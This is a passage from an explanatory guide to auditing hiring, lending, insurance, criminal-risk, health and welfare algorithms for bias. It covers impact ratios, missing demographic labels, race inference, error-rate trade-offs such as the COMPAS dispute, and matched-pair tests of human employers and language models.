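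A group as small as those four men can also distort every other group's result. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate, 75 per cent. If all four had, they would have become the reference group at 100 per cent, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1 to 0.75 even though Hispanic men's scores were the same. One New York audit seems to have dealt with this by choosing the reference only from groups that made up more than 2 per cent of the data. That is reasonable, but it departs from the city's definition and can produce ratios above 1. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 54 per cent of the audits, mostly because of the way one auditor aggregated its data.

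The 2 per cent exemption mostly affects Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, Native American and Alaska Native applicants, whose ratios are often missing from published audits. The auditor must still justify the omission and report the group's size and rate, so a reader can calculate the ratio. It would be better to print the ratio with its uncertainty and, if the software has not changed, to add earlier years' records until the group is large enough to test.

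### Applicants without a label

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and some employers do not let their vendor ask. In the pymetrics data, about 60 per cent of applicants have no recorded race. In 83 per cent of New York's audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

Most auditors leave out people who don't answer demographic questions. This doesn't distort the impact ratio if, within each group, those who answer have the same selection rate as those who don't. But suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.76, and the employer asks about sex late in the process. Everyone the software selected answers, but only half of the others do. The labelled data then show 50 of 75 men and 38 of 69 women selected, so the ratio rises from a failing 0.76 to a passing 0.83.

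Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far missing labels could move each published ratio. Let x be the number of unlabelled applicants. A group's selection rate would be lowest if all x belonged to it and the software had rejected every one of them, and highest if all x belonged to it and the software had selected every one:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

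Dividing a group's lowest and highest possible selection rates by the reference group's rate gives bounds on the impact ratio. Suppose the software selects 40 of a group's 100 labelled applicants, another 50 applicants have no label, and the reference rate is 0.5. The reported ratio is 0.8. The group's true rate could be as low as 40/150 (0.27) or as high as 90/150 (0.6), so the ratio lies between 0.53 and 1.2. A ratio above 1 would mean that this group had the highest selection rate.

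By this method, 70 per cent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could bound might be below 0.8. This figure reflects uncertainty about the unlabelled applicants and is not an estimate of how many tools discriminate. It includes ratios that were already below 0.8, and the method counts every unlabelled applicant as a member of the group being examined.

The figure falls to 28 per cent if the unlabelled applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the labelled ones. In the example, a group that makes up a fifth of the labelled applicants would get ten of the 50, and the range would narrow to between 0.73 and 0.91. This range still allows for the software having rejected or selected all ten. If the unlabelled applicants also had the same selection rates as the labelled ones, the ratio would stay at 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed research on how employers collect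 this information and doubt that even the proportions would match.

An auditor with the decision log can narrow the range of possible ratios more than an outsider with the published summary, because the log records what happened to the unlabelled applicants. If the software selected 20 of the 50, the group's rate is lowest when the 30 rejected applicants belong to it (40/130) and highest when the 20 successful ones do (60/120). If the reference rate stays at 0.5, the ratio lies between 0.62 and 1. But the reference rate could also change. If the reference group has 100 labelled members and the 20 successful applicants belong to it, its rate rises to 0.58 and the lower bound falls back to 0.53.

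The bounds are almost uninformative for very small groups. DCWP's first example has 250 people of unknown sex or race, so the ratio for the 17 Native American women could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.84.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

When applicants have not stated their race, an auditor can try to estimate it. DCWP forbids this in New York's hiring audits, but the practice is common in lending. Mortgage lenders report their applicants' race under a federal disclosure law, while most other lenders have no record of it. Under federal guidelines, examiners are to consider "surrogate methods" for lenders outside that law, according to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025). In 2014, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published an assessment of the method its own researchers and supervisors used. The bureau has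 since dropped disparate impact from its credit rules.

That method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname and adjusts them for where the applicant lives. Suppose 60 per cent of people with the surname are white and 40 per cent are Black, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to one in every 100,000 white Americans and four in every 100,000 Black Americans. Multiplying the surname share by the neighbourhood figure for each group gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black. Dividing each result by their total, 2.2, gives probabilities of 27 per cent for white and 73 per cent for Black. A variant called BIFSG also uses the first name.

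The auditor then has to turn the probabilities into groups. One option is to give each applicant the most likely label, which would count this applicant as Black. Another is to label only applicants with a probability above a threshold such as 80 per cent, which would leave this applicant out. A third is to divide the application, counting 0.73 of it towards the Black total and 0.27 towards the white total.

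*An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) explains that the multiplication is valid only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Often they are related, as among Asian Americans, where a Vietnamese surname is more likely in a neighbourhood that many Vietnamese families have moved to. The paper addresses this by adding data from state voter files on which surnames occur where.

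*STRATA* (2025), which presents a rival method, puts BISG's overall accuracy in the low-to-mid 80s per cent. The errors tend to hide the disparity an auditor is looking for. Suppose a lender approves 80 per cent of white applicants and 60 per cent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. If a fifth of the people labelled Black are really white, and a twentieth of those labelled white are really Black, the measured approval rates are 64 per cent for Black applicants and 79 per cent for white applicants. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, and the ratio rises to 0.81. *STRATA* cites research on small-business lending in which such errors distorted the measured gap in approvals by up to 43 per cent. Better overall accuracy may not solve this, because a method can classify most people correctly and still mislabel much of a minority as belonging to the majority.

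The example assumes that mislabelled people are otherwise typical of their race, but they may not be. A Black applicant in a mostly white neighbourhood is more likely to be mistaken for white, and may also be richer than the average Black applicant. Errors of this kind could exaggerate a gap as well as hide it. McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023) report in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that they usually make disparities look smaller.

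Their correction uses surnames to help estimate race, and assumes that surnames have no other connection with the outcome once race, address and other recorded facts are taken into account. On North Carolina voter records, it cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84 per cent. It is uncertain whether it would work as well for loans. The assumption would fail if a lender's software penalised particular surnames, which is the case an auditor most needs to catch.

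### Colorado's draft test for insurers

Colorado's insurance regulator has drafted a test that relies on inferred race, but the test is not in force. Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers that use external consumer data, such as credit histories or shopping habits, to set up controls against racial discrimination and to correct any discrimination found by the state's required tests, which the state has not yet adopted. In October 2025, the division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing their testing in the 2024 and 2025 annual reports only. A June 2026 version extended the waiver until the rules exist and applied it to car and health insurers too, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

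The Colorado Division of Insurance's 2023 *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would require life insurers to use BIFSG to class each applicant as Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or white. The insurer would then run a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor affects the chance of approval when the others are equal. It could control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. If a minority group's approval rate differed from the white rate by at least five percentage points, with a p-value below 0.05, the insurer would have to look for the cause.

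A threshold in percentage points can give different results from the four-fifths rule. Under the draft, approval rates of 95 and 89 per cent would trigger further testing despite a ratio of 0.94, while rates of 10 and 6 per cent would not, despite a ratio of 0.6. If errors in inferring race shrink measured gaps by a quarter, as in the lending example, a true difference of six points would be measured as 4.5 and would not trigger further testing. Because the draft makes the five control factors optional, an insurer could try 32 combinations unless it had to commit to one beforehand.

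The draft tests prices with a similar regression on the premium per $1,000 of cover. Further testing follows if the difference between a group's premiums and those of white customers is statistically significant and the group pays at least 5 per cent more than the average for all policies. That average includes the group's own premiums. If half the customers are Hispanic and pay $2.16 while the other half are white and pay $2.00, the Hispanic customers pay 8 per cent more than the white ones but only 4 per cent more than the average, which is below the threshold.

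To find the cause of a gap, the insurer would run two more regressions with all its variables, one without each applicant's estimated race and one with it. Under the draft, any external variable whose coefficient differs between the two is unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must remedy it. The idea is sensible, since a variable acting as a proxy for race should lose some of its effect once race is in the model. But adding almost any factor to a regression shifts the other coefficients a little, so without a minimum size for the change, nearly every external variable that reached this step would fail.

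## Comparing error rates where the true outcome is known

Some records show what happened after the software assessed someone, such as whether a borrower repaid, a defendant was arrested again, a patient fell ill or a benefits claim turned out to be wrong. With these records, an auditor can count the software's mistakes, which selection rates do not show, and check whether one group suffers more of them.

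Take software that flags defendants as likely to reoffend. It assesses 100 people, and two years later the records show who did.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 45 |

The usual measures all come from these four numbers:

- The base rate is the share of everyone who reoffended, here 40 of 100.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the software flagged, 15 of 60, or 25 per cent.
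- The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it failed to flag, 10 of 40, also 25 per cent.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who reoffended, 30 of 45, or 67 per cent. The other 33 per cent is the false discovery rate.

Calibration extends the idea of positive predictive value to scores with many levels. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, also require the score to equal that rate, so that 70 per cent of the people who score 0.7 reoffend in each group. They point out that a badly calibrated score gives its users a reason to treat the groups differently, because the same number stands for different risks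 in each group.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that US courts consider, among other factors, when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. ProPublica's 2016 *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how journalists tested it on defendants in Broward County, Florida. They obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 cases, just under 4 per cent of the matches were wrong. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists counted defendants who scored above 4, the top of the "low" band, as flagged.

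| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged. White defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black ones to have been rated low risk. When only "high" scores (8 to 10) counted as a flag, the gap in false positive rates widened to three to one.

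Northpointe, the vendor, replied that the right measure was the last row of the table. A flag meant about the same chance of reoffending for either race, so a judge could read it the same way for both. ProPublica answered that the score looked very different to defendants it had wrongly classified as future criminals. Both sides had counted correctly, but Northpointe was measuring how far a judge could trust a flag, while ProPublica was measuring how likely someone who would not reoffend was to get one.

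The journalists made a mistake in building the data. They left out non-reoffenders they could not follow for two years, but kept reoffenders whom the same rule should have excluded. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent, yet barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. The small table above can show why. If every reoffender in it counted twice, the false negative rate would be 20 of 80, still 25 per cent, and the false positive rate would stay at 15 of 60. But the positive predictive value would rise from 67 to 80 per cent, because it is calculated from reoffenders and non-reoffenders together. An auditor whose records over-represent one outcome can therefore trust the error rates more than the predictive values.

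COMPAS did less well on the kind of test Northpointe used when the journalists compared men with women. Among people rated high risk, 61.2 per cent of the men reoffended within two years but only 47.5 per cent of the women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

### Why the measures conflict

When base rates differ, software that makes mistakes cannot satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute. For example, group A might have 50 reoffenders among 100 people, and group B 20 among 100. In each group, the software flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend. It then wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in group A who do not reoffend (40 per cent), but only 8 of the 80 in group B (10 per cent).

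| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 20 | 8 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 30 | 72 |
| Positive predictive value | 30/50 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |
| False negative rate | 20/50 = 40% | 8/20 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% |

The false positive rates are four to one. To bring group B's up to 40 per cent, the software would have to flag 32 of its 80 non-reoffenders, and then only 12 of the 44 people flagged, or 27 per cent, would reoffend. Chouldechova gives the general relation, with p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates:

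FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (below 100 per cent) and the same false negative rate, but different base rates (p), their false positive rates must differ. Applying the formula to the Broward County data, if Black defendants had the same positive predictive value and false positive rate as white defendants, their false negative rate would rise from 28 to about 70 per cent.

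Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar theorem for scores. Their three conditions were calibration in each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the data allow perfect prediction, and they can approximately hold only if the data are close to one of those exceptions. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so human judges face the same limit.

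An unequal false positive rate is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that software treats people of equal risk differently. It can still matter a great deal to the people affected. If a flag meant 12 months in jail and no flag meant release, then among Broward County defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants. Chouldechova found that the gap shrank after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, but the odds of a false flag were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

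So the auditor has to choose which equality to test before seeing the figures. The best guide is how the flag affects people. False positives matter most when a flag leads to a penalty, and false negatives matter most when it leads to help. Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to give up equal predictive values, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group. But a cut-off that depends on race is disparate treatment, so an American company that did this would replace one legal risk with another.

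It is also easy to produce a calibrated score that harms people. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) notes that a score can look calibrated because it ignores information, and compares this to redlining, the old practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods. For example, half the residents of a district might have a 90 per cent chance of repaying a loan and the other half a 30 per cent chance. A lender that looks only at addresses gives everyone there a score of 60. This score is calibrated because 60 per cent of them would repay, but if the cut-off is 70, the lender rejects everyone, including the reliable half. An auditor can't detect this from scores and outcomes alone, and also needs to see what information the lender had but didn't use.

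### Calibrated for cost, biased on need

A score can also be well calibrated for the wrong outcome, as with the US health-care algorithm that picked patients for extra care by predicting their costs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it with unusually complete access to its scores, inputs and target, and to the patients' later health. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the extra-care programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

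The researchers compared the costs and health of Black and white patients with the same score from the algorithm, which did not use race. The algorithm predicted cost well. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 in the following year and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26 per cent more than the 3.8 among white patients. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients with the same score. Black patients could be sicker at similar cost because they cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

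Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate that the Black share of automatically selected patients could rise to 46.5 per cent. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses that the patients turned out to have, so no real algorithm could do quite as well. The new models they trained are a fairer guide to what a developer could achieve. Under the model that predicted total cost, 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7 per cent under the model that predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The second model was less accurate at identifying high-cost patients, since those it picked accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, against 16.5 per cent for those picked by the first.

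Human review did little to correct the fault. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected from a random choice among patients with similar scores.

The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the algorithm's target to a mixture of health and cost, with the same inputs and training method, cut the excess to 7,758. Companies rarely confirm an audit's findings about their own products in this way.

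### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to test and correct its Smart Check software before relying on it. Smart Check scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged those that an investigator should examine. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. For Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, journalists got the code through a records request. Data protection law kept them from seeing individual records, so the city ran tests they had designed and sent back the totals.

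For the original model, those totals gave four different comparisons of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

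The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply base rates of about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, so some conflict between the measures was unavoidable.

The city chose to equalise the second measure, arguing that this spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. That aim is defensible, but the measure understates the gap for honest applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged overall, and 1.7 times as likely among people with nothing to investigate.

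The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Westerners, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The city also tested its own caseworkers for comparison, which few organisations do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

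To correct the model, the data scientists gave less weight in training to past non-Western applicants whose files had merited investigation and more to those whose files had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. On the same test applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap in false discovery rates widened, and so did the existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

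From June to August 2023, the corrected model screened every incoming application, and the result reversed. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, but the share of cases that warranted investigation hardly improved. The city abandoned the project that November.

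Lighthouse Reports could explain only part of this. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged about 7 per cent of real applicants, so the cut-off was probably too low. That would explain the extra investigations but not the change in who was harmed by them. Chance may have contributed, since three months of applications leave few people in each group once the auditor splits them by nationality, decision and outcome. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier figures. Even so, the pilot is good evidence that a correction that works on past applicants may fail on new ones, so a city should repeat the test in live use.

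Amsterdam checked for bias, but Rotterdam told the same journalists that it had never run code to check whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias either. When the journalists tested Rotterdam's model in 2023, they found it biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers, according to the Pulitzer Center.

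### Missing and misleading outcomes

All of these tests need a recorded outcome, and the decision itself often prevents anyone from recording one. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Suppose it approves 60 of 100 applicants and 54 of them repay. If 35 of the 40 it rejected would also have repaid, it turned away 39 per cent of the applicants who would have repaid. If only 5 would have, it turned away 8 per cent. The lender's records are the same in both cases. Hiring has the same gap, since nobody measures how well a rejected candidate would have done the job. In fraud detection the gap is reversed, because investigators check the people whom the software flags and may never discover errors among the rest.

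An auditor can learn some of the missing outcomes by arranging for some decisions to be made without the score. A lender could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally reject, and a benefits office could investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. Both cost money, and the second puts innocent people through an investigation. Without such a sample, the auditor can still report the repayment rate among approved borrowers in each group, but should not call it an error rate for all applicants.

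Recorded outcomes can be wrong as well as missing. COMPAS predicts arrests, while a court wants to know about crimes, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes. For example, suppose two groups both match the small table at the start, with 40 reoffenders each and a true false positive rate of 25 per cent. Police catch 80 per cent of the reoffenders in the first group and 40 per cent in the second, whether or not the software flagged them. In the first group, 32 people have a new arrest, and the software appears to have wrongly flagged 21 of the other 68, or 31 per cent. In the second, 16 have a new arrest, and it appears to have wrongly flagged 33 of the other 84, or 39 per cent. An auditor would report a bias against the second group that comes only from the difference in policing. With different numbers,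 the same problem could hide a real bias.

A model that better predicts the recorded outcome can be worse at predicting the true one. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, describe two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But a model that uses the address will predict more arrests for that person and give them the higher risk score. In simulations, adding the neighbourhood improved predictions of arrest but worsened predictions of crime where neighbourhood had little to do with crime. In those cases, an auditor who treated arrests as the true outcome would have chosen the model that was worse at predicting crime.

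Amsterdam's records had a similar weakness. The city admitted that deciding which files were "investigation worthy" was partly subjective. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of foreign applicants, the records would have counted some of the model's false positives as correct. An auditor can reduce this problem by using an outcome that the original decision-makers did not control, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with blood tests. For welfare claims, the nearest equivalent would be to have a second investigator re-examine a random sample of files without seeing the applicant's name, nationality or first result.

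## Building matched pairs of fictitious applicants

Auditors can test whether an applicant's name affected a decision by hiding it, as in a blind second review of a welfare file, but they more often change the name and keep everything else the same. They start with a fictitious application, called a base profile, and make versions of it that differ only in the characteristic being tested. Two such versions form a matched pair. If the software advances one and rejects the other, the pair is discordant.

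Matched pairs are the usual test for disparate treatment because both applicants in each pair have the same qualifications. Economists call this method a correspondence experiment.

### The design step by step

1. Write the base profiles, or sample them from real applications and remove whatever identifies the owner. Include many near the cut-off, because a pair that the software would reject under any name cannot be discordant.
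2. Choose a signal of the characteristic, such as a name, a pronoun, a club or an address.
3. Cross the signals with the profiles, so that every profile has a version for every group. With 100 profiles, four racial groups and two sexes, this makes 800 applications.
4. Randomise which of a group's names goes on which profile, and the order in which the versions go in. If all the men's versions went in on Monday and all the women's on Tuesday, a software update on Monday night would look like a sex difference.
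5. Fix the job advertisement, the settings and, for a language model, the prompt (the instructions it receives). They should match the employer's own.
6. Submit each version separately and record the decision.
7. Count the discordant pairs in each direction. If only the man advances in 60 of 1,000 pairs and only the woman in 40, the men's selection rate is two percentage points higher.

A recruiter would notice two identical résumés with different names. Experiments on people therefore randomly assign names to different résumés and use large samples to even out differences in quality. A language model that receives each application in a fresh session has no memory of the previous one, so the auditor can submit the same résumé twice, changing only the name.

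### What the experiments on employers found

Most later studies copy the design of Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). The researchers took résumés that job seekers in Boston and Chicago had posted online, removed the names and contact details, and sorted them into higher and lower quality. They then answered about 1,300 newspaper advertisements, usually with four résumés each, two of higher quality and two of lower. At each quality level, one résumé had a white-sounding name and the other a Black-sounding name.

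Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black-sounding names. Most advertisements brought no callbacks. Of the 220 that brought at least one, employers favoured the white-sounding names in 111, favoured the Black-sounding names in 46 and treated the two groups equally in 63. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black-sounding names.

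*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) examined which companies were responsible for such gaps. The researchers sent 83,643 applications to 108 large firms, aiming for 125 entry-level jobs at each firm and eight applications for each job. Within 30 days, firms contacted 25.1 per cent of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0 per cent of those with distinctively Black names. The 20 per cent of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

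In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, the average gap between men and women was almost exactly zero, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women. An auditor who pools results across a vendor's models for many clients could miss biases that cancel out in the same way. The firms' hiring websites ran on software from several outside suppliers. Because the gaps varied little between suppliers, Kline and colleagues concluded that screening algorithms probably did not cause the differences between firms.

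### Fourteen language models and McNemar's test

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this design to fourteen language models. They matched each of 6,006 real job postings with four pairs of fictitious candidates, giving 24,024 pairs per model. Within a pair, only the first and last names differed. They prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero.

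For one older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, only the white-named candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate in 443. If race made no difference on average, each discordant pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b pairs in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

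Subtracting 1 corrects slightly for the use of whole numbers. By convention, a result is significant if the statistic is above 3.84, the square of the 1.96 used for z. Here the statistic is (510 − 1)²/1,396, or about 186.

Pairs in which both candidates got the same answer drop out of McNemar's formula, but they count towards the size of the gap, which is 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The ordinary test for two selection rates, which ignores the pairing, would give a z of about 8. The comparable figure from McNemar's test, the square root of its statistic, is 13.6. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the variation between strong and weak candidates.

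The table gives the results for all fourteen models, with a McNemar statistic worked out from the counts. A positive gap favours white names.

| Model | "Yes" rate | Gap (points) | Only white name advances | Only Black name advances | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 185.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 | 428 | 467 | 1.6 |
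| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | 1,099 | 1,183 | 3.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 926 | 1,016 | 4.1 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 786 | 881 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | 23.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 46.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 404 | 571 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 | 27.7 |
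| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 543 | 792 | 46.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | 104.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 143.1 |

None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names. The results for two of the nine, Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, are no longer significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. The four pairs for each posting are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also analysed the data by posting, and the main results did not change. In a similar test by sex, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other twelve models tested favoured women. The largest gap in women's favour was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku.

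Gao and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeded that of human employers, which they put at 1.6 points. But the main figure from Kline and colleagues is 2.1 points, almost the same as the model's. The employers' gap also had a larger relative effect. Employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, so a gap of two points cut a Black applicant's chances by about 8 per cent. The model advanced 91 per cent, so a similar gap cut them by about 2 per cent. The model's impact ratio was about 0.98, which easily passes the four-fifths rule, although the evidence of different treatment is overwhelming.

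Changing the name changed GPT-5.4-mini's answer in 1,775 pairs, more than for GPT-3.5-turbo, but the changes went in each direction about equally often, so the model has no significant racial gap. The model would pass a standard that forbids a gap between groups but fail one that requires the same decision for the same application. Some of these changes may be noise, which an auditor can measure by submitting some applications twice under the same name.

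The paper attributes the reversal to developers' later training, which aims to make models behave acceptably but, on this account, pushed them past neutrality. This is plausible, but the study does not test it, and only one of the models dates from before 2024. With the same prompt, GPT-oss-120b advanced 13 per cent of candidates in the race test and 45 per cent in the sex test, so something other than the names may have differed between the two runs.

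### Why studies disagree about the direction

An earlier study found the opposite bias in GPT-3.5. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and had eight language models rate the candidates from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates moderately higher than white ones. GPT-3.5's gaps were about average among the eight.

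The two studies may have used different releases of GPT-3.5. They also gave it different tasks. One asked for a single word about a short profile, while the other asked for a written summary and a rating based on a full application. Either way, knowing a model's generation, such as GPT-3.5, is not enough to predict which group it will favour.

Gaebler and colleagues checked whether small changes to their task affected the results. They reworded the prompt by translating it into another language and back, left out the interviews, told the model to follow federal discrimination guidance, and replaced the Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The pattern held after every change. This is good evidence about how GPT-3.5 rates teaching applications, but it doesn't show how the model behaves on other tasks.

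A model can favour women for interviews but estimate higher salaries for men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public résumés and had five models estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The men's versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent, while racial gaps were less consistent. As a recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated $899 more for men, although it had favoured women for phone interviews in the fourteen-model test. Models may be reproducing the pay gap in their training data when they estimate salaries.

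Besides the name, those versions also differed in adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues tested the two kinds of cue separately on 300 résumés, using four models in both roles. The male adjectives and phrases raised the estimate in all eight cases, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. An auditor who changes several cues together can find that a model responds to the combination, but needs to test them separately to find out which cue matters.

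Other recent studies found little bias from names. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés whose names signalled race, ethnicity or Indian caste, and found little or no bias. A study of this size could easily miss a gap like that of GPT-3.5-turbo. At the same rate of disagreement, about 12 of 210 pairs would be discordant. If those split eight to four, the McNemar statistic would be 0.75, far below the 3.84 threshold. Roy and colleagues also collected numerical scores, which can reveal smaller shifts than yes-or-no answers.

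In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran put different names on the same base profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that none of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Having the model rank applicants instead of rating them affected the results about as much as race or sex did.

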